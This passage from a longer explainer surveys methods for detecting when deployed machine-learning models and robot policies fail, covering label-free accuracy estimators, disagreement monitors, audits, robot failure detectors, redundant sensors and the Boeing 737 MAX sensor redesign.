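Accuracy estimators try to answer the owner's question directly. They use the model's confidence on new cases, corrected with a set of old cases whose right answers are known. Suppose a model was right on 900 of 1,000 old cases, with an average confidence of 96%, and its average confidence this month is 91%. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe three common corrections:

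| Method | Step on the old cases | Estimate for this month |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | Find the excess of confidence over accuracy, here 6 points | 91% − 6 points = 85% |
| Average thresholded confidence | Find the confidence level that 900 of the 1,000 cases exceed | The share of new cases above that level |
| Temperature scaling | Rescale the scores until average confidence is 90% | The average rescaled confidence |

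The owner then sets an alarm for any estimate below a chosen limit. Garg and colleagues proposed thresholded confidence as a practical estimator alongside their impossibility result.

Across 197 shifts in three image-classification tasks, accuracy estimates from the best existing method were off by an average of 4.86 percentage points. Li and colleagues reduced this error to 3.09 points by combining several estimators, most of which used a separate correction for each predicted class. That is impressive without any new labels, but an average error of three points still makes a five-point fall in accuracy hard to detect reliably. Even with the new method, estimates of sensitivity, the share of true cases a model detects, were off by an average of 15.84 points. In medicine, sensitivity often matters more than accuracy. When the new data contained only the two rarest classes, separate corrections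 reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 points to 21.7, still far too large to be useful.

These estimators can fail completely when a model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. If the solvent adds 40 to every gas reading, the sorter marks every crate as spoiled with almost total confidence. All three methods then estimate an accuracy near 100%, but the true accuracy is 50%. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such methods usually assume that the right answer for a given input stays the same. The spill breaks that assumption, because a reading of 50 used to mean a spoiled crate and now often means a good one. Li and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample when the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed.

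### Looking for disagreement

Several models can fit the old data equally well and still give different answers on new data. When they do, they can't all be right, so their disagreement is a reason to doubt the deployed model. In the cold store, the rule "spoiled above 15" fits the original crates about as well as "spoiled between 15 and 40". The two rules disagree about a reading of 60, so a monitor that compares them could detect the spill. They almost always agree about the new supplier's crates, which have readings around 5 and 25, so the monitor would not raise an alarm for that harmless shift.

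Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this idea into a monitor called D3M, for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. It works in three stages:

1. **Train.** The model's last layer learns a probability distribution over its scores instead of a single score for each class. The average of this distribution gives the model's ordinary prediction.
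2. **Calibrate.** The software takes a batch of old inputs, without their labels, and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the distribution. For each set, it calculates the share of predictions that differ from the ordinary ones, and it keeps the largest share. It repeats this for 1,000 batches.
3. **Deploy.** The software does the same with a batch of new inputs. With a 10% false alarm target, it raises an alarm if the largest share reaches the top tenth of the values from the old batches.

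Once deployed, D3M doesn't need the training data, which helps hospitals that can't keep patient records on every device. It also doesn't retrain anything.

The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealized version that searches every model with a low error rate on the old data for the one that disagrees most. They assume two classes and no concept shift. If no such model disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new data than on the old, the false alarm rate stays close to its target, given enough training data. For detection, let ξ be the largest increase in disagreement that any of these models shows, and let ε be the deployed model's error rate on old data. The number of new inputs that guarantees detection grows in proportion to

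1 ÷ (ξ − 2ε)²

With an error rate of 5%, a 30-point rise in disagreement leaves a margin of 20 points. A 20-point rise leaves a margin of 10, so the guarantee requires four times as many inputs. With an error rate of 10%, a 20-point rise leaves no margin, and the guarantee no longer holds. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the chance of detection can be barely higher than the chance of a false alarm if the alternatives already disagree with the model as much on the old data as on the new. A more accurate model makes this less likely.

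Disagreement can rise without accuracy falling, however. If a crate gave a reading of 60 because it was rotten, the alternatives would still disagree and the monitor could raise an alarm, although the sorter was right. The proof meant to connect disagreement to lost accuracy also has a gap. It shows that disagreement implies a real loss of accuracy if the disagreement rate rises by at least twice the total variation distance between old and new inputs, plus a further margin. But no event's probability can change by more than that distance, so the condition can't hold once the inputs have changed.

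The practical version also searches much less widely than the ideal one. Nguyen and colleagues found that the alternatives mostly agreed with the ordinary prediction because only the last layer varies. To add randomness, they draw each answer according to its probability. The result then depends partly on the model's own confidence, so D3M could easily miss the solvent, which makes the sorter almost certain of every answer.

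Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets where models are known to do worse on the new data. These are the detection rates with batches of 50 new inputs:

| Method | Heart disease, other hospitals | Everyday photos, newly collected | Lymph-node slides, another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier separating old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
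| Several models' uncertainty | 64% | 68% | 82% |

Detectron is an earlier disagreement monitor that needs the training data and has to train more models during deployment. D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts in each of the three datasets when it had 200 inputs, and 38% to 89% when it had 10.

These rates are probably optimistic. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected deterioration with them, which an owner can't do without a sample of the future failure. They also counted only training runs whose false alarm rate on old data was below 10%, though an owner could apply that check before deployment.

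The hospital test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later half-year periods, and D3M raised few alarms. In another test, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died within 14 days, then added patients over 85, of whom 7.8% did. Performance fell as the share of older patients grew, and D3M detected the larger shifts, but so did the other methods. The hospital results are good evidence that D3M can avoid needless alarms. They provide less evidence about how it handles gradual declines, because the researchers created the only decline in the data by mixing age groups.

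### Auditing a random sample

Obtaining some right answers avoids most of these assumptions. The cold store's owner could have a worker open ten randomly chosen crates a day. Random choice matters because customer complaints mostly reveal spoiled crates that the sorter passed, not good ones it threw away. These audits can also detect a concept shift, which doesn't show up in the inputs. But a lender can't audit rejected applicants this way unless it lends to some of them as a test.

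Suppose a model was 90% accurate and its owner wants to know if its accuracy has fallen to 85%. One plan is to audit 250 random cases and raise an alarm if the model got at least 34 wrong. A model that is still 90% accurate sets off this alarm about 4% of the time, and one that has fallen to 85% does so about 76% of the time. Detecting the fall 90% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%, takes about 360 cases.

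This plan allows only one look at the results. Repeated checks add false alarms, as with Niggemann's pumps. An owner who ran an ordinary 5% test after every case would eventually get a false alarm. Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising one, however often the owner checks.

A simple version works like a bet. The owner starts with an imaginary $1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each wrong prediction and by 0.944 (0.85 ÷ 0.90) after each right one. If the model is still 90% accurate, the money stays the same on average, because 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 is 1. In a fair game like this, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The owner can therefore check the total after every case and raise an alarm at $20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm will be no higher than that.

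If accuracy has fallen to 85%, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.0122 per case. It has to reach log 20, about 3.0, which takes about 250 cases. At ten audits a day, that is 25 days, plus any wait for the right answers. The size of the fall makes a large difference, even when the owner designs the bets for it:

| Accuracy after the fall | Audited cases before an alarm |
|---|---|
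| 80% | about 70 |
| 85% | about 250 |
| 88% | about 1,400 |

These figures assume that the fall occurs just as the test begins. The logarithm of the money is the CUSUM total without its reset to zero, so a long healthy period before the fall delays the alarm. If the first 1,000 cases are healthy, the extra delay is about 890 cases. Restoring the reset removes this extra delay, but the guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms rather than the chance of ever having one.

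### Continuous tests with few labels

The bet also requires the owner to know the old accuracy exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas dropped this requirement in work first released in 2021. Their test calculates an upper bound on the old error rate from a labelled sample. After each new label, it updates a lower bound on the current error rate, which is designed to hold at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the owner chooses, such as two percentage points. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit, whatever form the shift takes. Labels may arrive late and in batches.

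When the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which can hide a recent fall in accuracy. If a model is 90% accurate for 1,000 audited cases and then drops to 80%, its average error rate takes another 1,000 cases to rise from 10% to 15%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does.

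*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer true labels because a second model labels the remaining cases. Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 12% on a large unlabelled batch. On a small audited sample, they imply 11%, but the true answers show 15%. The method adds the four-point difference to the 12% and estimates 16%. The estimate is correct on average even if the second model is poor, though a better second model makes it more precise.

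In one test, the researchers gradually added noise to images and supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm about 160 steps later, compared with about 200 steps for true labels alone. A label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) never raised an alarm during the test. When Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model answering questions, the new method cut the delay from about 250 steps to 220. The second model shortened the delays by 20% and 12%, which is useful but doesn't replace the audits. The researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

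### A sepsis model in use

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by 2021. Its developer had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for ranking patients with sepsis above those without it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent check of 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Nguyen and colleagues cite a commentary on the model's shortcomings when they argue for monitoring.

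An audit could have found the gap much sooner. By a standard approximation, a random sample of 750 stays, about 50 of them with sepsis, would usually be enough to distinguish an AUC of 0.63 from 0.76. The hospital had about that many stays in an average week of the study, although confirming which patients had sepsis would have taken longer. Some of the gap may reflect different definitions of sepsis.

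The choice of baseline would have mattered even more than the number of cases. The known fall was from the developer's figures to the hospital's. If the model was this weak from its first day at the hospital, a monitor that used the hospital's early results as its baseline would have found no decline.

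## Can a robot's failure be detected while it is still acting?

An accuracy monitor can take hundreds of cases to detect a decline. But a robot putting dishes in a cabinet may have only a few seconds between a bad grip and a broken plate, so its monitor has to detect a failure during that single attempt.

These robots run on learned policies, which are models usually trained on recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. The most general kind is a vision-language-action model. It receives camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction such as "close the drawer", and plans a short sequence of movements. The robot makes some or all of them, and then the model plans again from new images. In the experiments in *FailureSpot* (2026), a model called π0 planned 50 movements at a time, and the robot made only the first five before π0 planned again. According to *SAFE*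 (2025), such models succeed in as many as 80% to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% at new ones.

As the robot acts, a monitor updates a failure score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers measure the share of failed attempts that set off an alarm and the share of successful attempts that don't. The average of these two shares is called balanced accuracy, and random guessing would score 50%.

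Many simulators end an attempt when the robot succeeds but let a failing robot continue until time runs out, so a detector in these tests could separate failures from successes perfectly using only the length of each attempt. *SAFE* removes this clue by scoring all attempts at a task over the same number of steps.

### Reading the policy's internal features

The SAFE detector uses the numbers in the last layer of the robot's policy, just before the policy turns them into movements. In one simulated test, these numbers moved into the same region whenever the robot was failing, whatever the task. A small neural network, trained on successful and failed attempts, converts the numbers into a failure score in less than a millisecond. Training requires a label for whether each attempt failed, but not for when it went wrong.

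The detector detected when a robot missed an object but still made the placing motion, when a robot froze, and when an object slipped from the gripper. But it can detect a failure on a new task only if the policy's internal features resemble those from earlier failures.

The simulated tests used ten tasks from the LIBERO-10 benchmark, with three kept out of training, and eight from SimplerEnv, with two kept out. On the unseen tasks, the better version of the detector had an average AUC of 0.78 for ranking failed attempts above successful ones, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Its alarms came early in the attempts, potentially before the moment human annotators marked as the failure. In tests on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, no detector exceeded an AUC of 0.64 on the three unseen tasks. The real tasks were more varied, and their failures didn't cluster in one region.

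### Unfamiliar views and uncertain plans

Robot policies can cope with many unfamiliar scenes, so an alarm based only on unfamiliar camera images could be false. FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), therefore raises an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and the policy's plans are uncertain at the same time. It learns only from successful attempts.

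FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two small neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers for observations from successful attempts. It makes larger errors on unfamiliar observations because it was not trained on them, and the size of the error is the score.

FIPER measures uncertainty by having the policy generate many plans from the same observation and calculating their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Entropy is high when the plans scatter in all directions. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, entropy is low because they form two tight groups. Measuring the distance between plans would be misleading here, because the two groups are far apart even though either route is fine.

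Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair into place). It caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the attempt. But it raised false alarms in 35% of successful attempts, so its balanced accuracy was 78%. Balanced accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for the chair. When either sign alone could trigger an alarm, the detector caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful attempts.

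Each policy had learned a single task, so the tests varied details such as the size of the blocks or the rope's starting position but included no unseen tasks. The results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's settings by how well they worked in these same tests.

### Plans that contradict each other

Successive plans overlap, so a monitor can check whether they agree. Suppose a plan moves a gripper to 10, 12, 14 and 16 cm along a table. The robot makes the first two movements and plans again. If the new plan starts with 14 and 16 cm, it agrees with the old one. If it starts with 11 and 8 cm, it reverses direction, and a robot that keeps reversing is likely to fail.

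*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that includes such a check. A single pair of plans could differ by chance, so the check compares many possible plans from each moment and adds up the disagreement over the attempt. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, the check caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful attempts.

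The consistency check's accuracy on another task, pushing a T-shaped block, is less certain. Agia reports a balanced accuracy above 90%, but Römer and colleagues measured 71% with data from the same experiment when they added up disagreement over a recent window instead of the whole attempt. They also found that totals over the whole attempt work best when failed attempts last longer than successful ones, since longer attempts accumulate higher totals. Part of Agia's higher figure therefore probably reflects the length of the attempts.

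### Smoothly and confidently wrong

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) shows a simulated robot that picks up a bowl correctly but sets it down where the plate used to be, because the policy has memorized that location. If every plan leads smoothly to that spot, successive plans agree, and so do plans generated from the same observation. The plans would look the same if the plate were still there, so by the two-worlds argument, no monitor that reads only the plans can detect the mistake.

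Agia tested Sentinel on simulated tasks where most failures were of this consistent kind, including robots that stalled or drifted away. The consistency check caught only 44% of them. Sentinel therefore has a second part, a vision-language model that assesses from video of the attempt whether the robot is making progress. The model also receives the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. Together, the two parts caught 93% of failures, while false alarms rose by 7 percentage points.

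The judge needs video. When GPT-4o received a single image of the box-closing task instead, it flagged every successful attempt as a failure. It was also slow, taking an average of 14 seconds to respond. In tests with resized boxes, the consistency check raised its alarms after an average of 14.7 seconds and the judge after 21.0. This delay matters more when a robot is about to hit something than when it has stalled.

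In a real-world test, a robot tried to push a chair 20 times and failed ten times. Sentinel detected all ten failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm. Ten failures are too few to establish a detection rate near 100%. Each of the four tasks used to test Sentinel had its own policy, so the tests didn't cover unseen tasks.

A frozen camera could also produce consistent but wrong plans, because the policy would keep receiving the same picture. *ActFovea* (2026) checks whether movement in the images matches the robot's measured movement. In trials with replayed frozen images, this check triggered a safe stop every time.

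### Changing the policy slightly

A policy may produce the same wrong plan every time even though its training data gives that plan little support. Lee and Har test for this by making four copies of the policy, each with small random changes to its weights, and having all five policies plan from the same observation. Small changes should hardly affect the plan if training has firmly established what to do, so if the five plans differ, the situation may be outside what the policy learned. In the attempt with the moved plate, this detector raised an alarm before the robot put the bowl in the wrong place.

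Lee and Har ran 6,000 simulated attempts under twelve kinds of change, such as moved objects, new backgrounds and different colors, with ten tasks for each. Their detector had an average AUC of 0.87 and a balanced accuracy of 76%, and it raised alarms about 56% of the way through an attempt. Generating several plans from the unchanged policy gave an AUC of 0.81 and a balanced accuracy of 71%.

The hardest of the twelve was a set of tasks with moved objects, where the robot succeeded only 21% of the time. The new detector's AUC fell to 0.64 there, and the AUC of FIPER's entropy score fell to 0.43. An AUC below 0.5 for the entropy score means the robot's plans tended to be more certain when it failed than when it succeeded. Measuring sensitivity to small changes therefore reveals some confident mistakes that measuring uncertainty misses, but far from all of them.

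Lee and Har tested the detector on a real robot arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box and was now given a black one. The detector reached a balanced accuracy of 83% over 50 attempts and raised its alarms about halfway through an attempt, but FIPER's unfamiliarity score reached 91%. In a task this narrow, an unfamiliar image may be a good sign that the robot will fail. Neither experiment included unseen tasks.

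The method requires no training, but someone has to choose the size of the weight changes. In preliminary tests on the real arm, the best size gave an AUC of 0.75, while one three times as large gave 0.40. Finding the best size required ten examples of the arm failing its task, so an owner still needs some examples of failure.

### Several detectors on the same attempts

The figures so far come from different robots, tasks and measures, so they can't rank the methods. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, compared several detectors on the same attempts. These are the balanced accuracies on tasks that the detectors had not seen, using three policies:

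| Detector | LIBERO-10, OpenVLA policy | LIBERO-10, π0 policy | VLABench, π0.5 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 83% | 89% | 71% |
| SAFE, better version | 78% | 80% | 64% |
| Sentinel's consistency check | 62% | 49% | 59% |
| FIPER's entropy score | 60% | 61% | 59% |
| Unfamiliarity score like FIPER's | 51% | 52% | 55% |

Hide-and-Seek, the researchers' own detector, reads internal features and learns from failed attempts, as SAFE does. But SAFE's training treats every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including the good steps before the mistake. Hide-and-Seek instead learns to make the highest score in a failed attempt exceed the highest score in a successful one. It also learns to keep scores low before their sharpest rise and high afterwards.

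The consistency check and the entropy score were at a disadvantage because they had no failed attempts to learn from. That can't fully explain the results, because the researchers gave the unfamiliarity score failed attempts too, and it still did little better than guessing. The comparison also left out the combinations that FIPER and Sentinel rely on, so it tests only the individual parts of those monitors.

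On a real arm with two groups of tasks, Hide-and-Seek reached 91% and 97% on unseen tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE. Park and colleagues also tested a small vision-language model as a judge in simulation. It reached 71% and took 2.3 seconds per judgment, while Hide-and-Seek reached 84% and took a thousandth of a second. If the model judged the robot to be failing even once, the whole attempt was classified as a failure, which makes false alarms likely. A stronger model with a more forgiving rule might do much better.

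Warning times are harder to interpret than accuracy. An alarm 30% of the way through an attempt could come before or after the robot drops a cup, and existing datasets don't record when each failure began. For *FailureSpot*, researchers reviewed attempts frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the start of each failure from video, and their detector's alarms came close to those times.

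### Setting the threshold from successful attempts

All these detectors need a threshold, and most of the researchers set it by conformal calibration. This method limits false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. Suppose an owner will accept false alarms in 5% of successful attempts:

1. **Collect.** The robot completes 19 successful attempts that played no part in the detector's training.
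2. **Score.** The owner records the highest failure score in each attempt.
3. **Rank.** The owner sorts the 19 scores from lowest to highest and picks the one at position (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19, which is the highest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. **Monitor.** The detector raises an alarm if the score in a new attempt ever exceeds 0.70.

If a new successful attempt resembles the other 19, so that any order of the twenty is equally likely, it has a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of having the highest score. Niggemann's pump monitor needed 19 healthy recordings for the same reason. When the position isn't a whole number, the method rounds it up, so 50 attempts give position 49, the second-highest score. With ten attempts, as in Sentinel's real test, the lowest limit the method can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

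The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 attempts the owner might have collected. An unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. If the attempts are independent, about one set in seven leads to a false alarm rate above 10%.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A detector that produced random scores would meet the 5% limit on false alarms but catch only about 5% of failures. As Agia notes, a guarantee about detection would also require data from failed attempts.

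Some detectors use a threshold that varies over the attempt, because scores often rise as the robot works. One such threshold keeps the guarantee by limiting the chance of a false alarm at any point in the attempt. FIPER's main results used a simpler version without the guarantee. With the guaranteed version, its false alarm rate fell from 35% to 16%, but it caught 72% of failures instead of 91%, and its alarms came later, 47% of the way through the attempt instead of 30%. The 16% rate was still above the targets of 1% to 10%, probably in part because many test attempts took place in altered scenes.

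### When the surroundings change

The guarantee depends on new attempts resembling the calibration ones. Suppose the owner moves the robot to a cluttered kitchen, where it still succeeds but its failure scores are 0.20 higher. Any attempt that would have scored above 0.50 in the old kitchen now exceeds the 0.70 threshold. If 8 of the 19 calibration attempts scored above 0.50, about 40% of successful attempts will set off a false alarm. If the change lowers the scores of failed attempts instead, the detector will miss more failures.

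A new task can have the same effect. When *SAFE* calibrated its thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on unseen ones, false alarms exceeded the target in three of five sets of tests.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) responded by making the calibration attempts more varied. They put extra objects such as a soft toy near the target, changed the background or reworded the instruction, then ran the policy again. They used the new attempts both to train a SAFE-style detector and to set its threshold. They tested this approach on simulated tasks under new conditions and on a real arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting.

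The main measure was F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With a false alarm target of 10%, the scores were:

| Test | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Real arm, π0 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

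SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every test, but on the real arm both had lower F1 scores than a monitor that always raises an alarm. Such a monitor would be useless in practice, and its F1 score is inflated because more than half of the real attempts failed. Still, an F1 score of 0.30 probably means the detector missed most failures.

Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the added attempts also don't restore the guarantee. At best, the false alarm limit applies to new attempts with the same mix of conditions as the calibration set. If half the calibration attempts were in clutter, a 5% overall limit would allow a false alarm rate of up to 10% in clutter, and a robot that always worked in clutter could have that higher rate. Adding more kinds of change doesn't reliably help either. The detector generally did worse when the researchers added variations in lighting, table texture and wording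 than with just extra objects and simple rewording.

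## What extra sensing or feedback makes hidden errors visible?

Most of the robot detectors use signals the robot already produces. A designer can instead add information, for example with another sensor, a prediction of what a sensor should read, or a deliberate test. Each exposes only some errors.

### Two thermometers or three

Suppose the cold store's owner hangs a second thermometer next to the first. If one reads 4°C and the other 9°C, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. If a third reads 4.2°C, and no more than one of the three is faulty, the 9°C reading is the wrong one. A simple way to combine the three readings is to take the middle one, here 4.2°C, instead of the average, which the faulty thermometer has raised to 5.7°C. As long as the other two readings don't change, the middle one stays between 4.0 and 4.2°C however far the faulty thermometer strays.

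Comparing thermometers hung side by side in a cold room can reveal that one is broken, but not that the door is open, because the same stream of cold air reaches them all. Moving one to the far shelves would reveal the open door too, but a difference in readings could then mean either a broken thermometer or warm food.

### How many bad sensors a system can tolerate

Simple voting doesn't work when the sensors measure different things. Control theorists have a more general condition for linear systems, where each new state is a weighted sum of the previous state's variables and the control inputs. Such a system is observable if one can work out its state from its known inputs and its sensor readings over time. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) proves that one can recover the state despite up to s corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable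 after losing any 2s sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that this condition guarantees an exact answer only when the system and its sensors are free of noise.

The number is 2s rather than s because two different sets of s corrupted sensors can produce the same readings from different states. Suppose one sensor may be corrupted, and all sensors except A and B give the same readings in states x and y. If the state is x, a corrupted A can give the readings that y would produce. If the state is y, a corrupted B can give the readings that x would produce. In both cases, A's readings fit y and B's fit x, so nobody can tell which sensor to trust.

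If up to s sensors can be wrong, and the state can still be determined after removing any 2s sensors, then only the true state can agree with all but s of the sensors. Any other state that did so would match the true state on all but at most 2s sensors, and the matching readings are enough to determine the state, so the two would have to be the same. If the sensors are thermometers measuring the same temperature, at least one must be left after 2s are removed, so tolerating one bad thermometer takes three thermometers and tolerating two takes five. Detecting an error without finding the true temperature takes only s + 1.

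In general, the number of sensors alone doesn't determine whether a faulty one can be identified. A hypothetical cart on a rail has two position sensors and a speedometer. If one position sensor starts to read two meters too far, the speedometer can't show which one is right, because the cart's speed is the same either way. The cart fails the test for s = 1 because removing both position sensors leaves only the speedometer, which can't reveal where the cart is. Replacing the speedometer with a third position sensor would solve the problem, because position readings over time also reveal speed.

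Even when the condition holds, finding the bad sensors can take a lot of computation. *Fast state estimation under sensor attacks* (2020) describes exhaustive search as a simple way to find the state. Trying every possible set of bad sensors means checking 1,140 sets for 3 bad sensors among 20, but about 75 billion for 10 among 60.

*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the condition to systems where up to r actuators, such as valves or motors, may also be corrupted. After any 2s sensors are removed, the remaining readings must determine the state even if any 2r of the inputs are unknown. An owner could then use the recovered state and the system's equations to identify what was corrupted and tell a false reading from a failed action.

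### Sensors that fail together

A limit of s bad sensors is realistic only if failures are mostly independent. Suppose each of two thermometers has a 1% chance of being wrong on a given night. If they fail independently, both are wrong on one night in 10,000. But if a tenth of each thermometer's failures come from frost that forms on both, both are wrong on about one night in 930. The frosted thermometers may agree with each other, in which case comparing them would not reveal the error.

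A different kind of sensor usually helps more than extra thermometers of the same kind. A hundred of the same kind would still frost over together on one night in 1,000, and if frost affects two of three, a majority vote rejects the good reading. Similarly, radar would probably help a camera-only Tesla in sun glare more than another camera would.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but its automatic trim system, MCAS, relied on only one at a time. When that angle was too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. False readings from one sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

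The US aviation regulator's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) explains why the plane's electronics accepted the false readings. They could detect a broken circuit and stop marking the sensor's data as valid. But they still marked data from a bent or mis-calibrated sensor as valid, which the FAA calls "valid erroneous" data. An earlier repair had left the Lion Air sensor mis-calibrated.

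Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the problem. Boeing had intended every MAX to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. MCAS also compounded the error by repeatedly acting on the same false reading. Each time the pilots corrected the trim and released the switch, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

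The revised software compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight, because two readings aren't enough to tell which sensor is right. Air flows differently past the two sides of the plane, so the threshold can't be much lower, and smaller errors go undetected. Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle rises too high.

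When the sensors roughly agree, the software takes the middle value of the two readings and its own previous output. If the previous output was 3 degrees and the readings are 3 and 7, the new output is 3. This dampens a reading that swings up and down, but the previous output isn't an independent third measurement, because it came from the same two sensors.

European regulators wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data. According to Aviation Week's *Enhanced Angle-Of-Attack System Set For 737-10 Flight Tests*, they let the 737 MAX return to service after Boeing committed to develop a "synthetic" sensor that draws on different data. A third vane of the same type would probably have been more vulnerable to problems that can affect all the vanes, such as ice or a repeated repair mistake. Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* describes five software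 monitors that track the two physical sensors and automatically exclude a faulty one.

The FAA certified the first model with the new system, the MAX 10, on October 20, 2026, almost eight years after the Lion Air crash. According to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026), newly certificated 737s must have these protections from October 2027 and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. Boeing's 737 deputy chief pilot expects the new system to replace an extensive checklist for angle-sensor problems with a much simpler one (Boeing, *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload*, 2026).

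### Predicting the next reading

A system without a spare sensor can compare each reading with a prediction based on physics and its own recent actions. Engineers call the difference a residual.

Suppose the cold store's only thermometer now hangs in the middle of the room. Heat leaking in warms the room by 1°C every ten minutes, and the cooler at full power removes 2°C in the same time. The controller normally holds the room at 4°C by running the cooler at 50%. One night someone leaves the door open, so the room gains 1.6°C every ten minutes. The controller raises the cooler to 80% and still holds the room at 4°C. The reading looks normal, but it no longer matches the prediction:

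predicted reading = 4.0 + 1.0 − (0.8 × 2.0) = 3.4°C

residual = 4.0 − 3.4 = +0.6°C

If each reading has noise of 0.2°C, the residual has noise of about 0.28°C, because it depends on two readings. A residual of 0.6°C or more would occur by chance about once in 60 checks. After four checks, the residuals add up to about 2.4°C, but the noise in the total is still 0.28°C because the errors in the intermediate readings cancel. The owner could therefore be almost certain within 40 minutes that something had changed.

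Mistakes in the prediction add up too. If the leak is 1.1°C on a hot day instead of the assumed 1.0°C, the residuals also total 2.4°C after four hours, although nothing is wrong. Measuring the outdoor temperature would help correct this. The residual would stay at zero if the thermometer still hung beside the cooling outlet, where the open door changed neither the reading nor the command.

A residual also doesn't identify the cause. Suppose the door is shut but the cooler has lost three eighths of its power. At 80% it removes 1°C every ten minutes, which balances the normal leak. The reading, the command and the residual are the same as with the open door.

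### Switching the cooler off

A deliberate test can separate these two causes. The controller switches the cooler off for ten minutes and measures how far the temperature rises:

| What is wrong | Cooler setting before the test | Residual before the test | Rise with the cooler off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 1.0°C |
| Door open | 80% | +0.6°C | 1.6°C |
| Cooler weakened | 80% | +0.6°C | 1.0°C |
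| Thermometer stuck at 4°C | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The test also exposes the stuck thermometer, which ordinary operation can't reveal while the command stays at 50%. But it doesn't replace the residual, because the rise is the same whether the cooler is weakened or healthy.

The test warms the food. With 0.2°C of noise in each reading, a ten-minute test that compares one reading from the start with one from the end confuses an open door with a weak cooler about 14% of the time. A twenty-minute test reduces the error rate to about 2%, but the room warms to 7.2°C if the door is open. Taking four independent readings at each end of a ten-minute test also reduces the error rate to about 2% and keeps the room below 6°C.

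Running the cooler at full power would be a safer test for the food, but it would make an open door harder to distinguish from a weak cooler. The temperature would fall by 0.4°C in ten minutes with the door open and by 0.25°C with the weak cooler, a difference of 0.15°C instead of 0.6°C. Ordering stock in the simulated warehouse involved the same trade-off.

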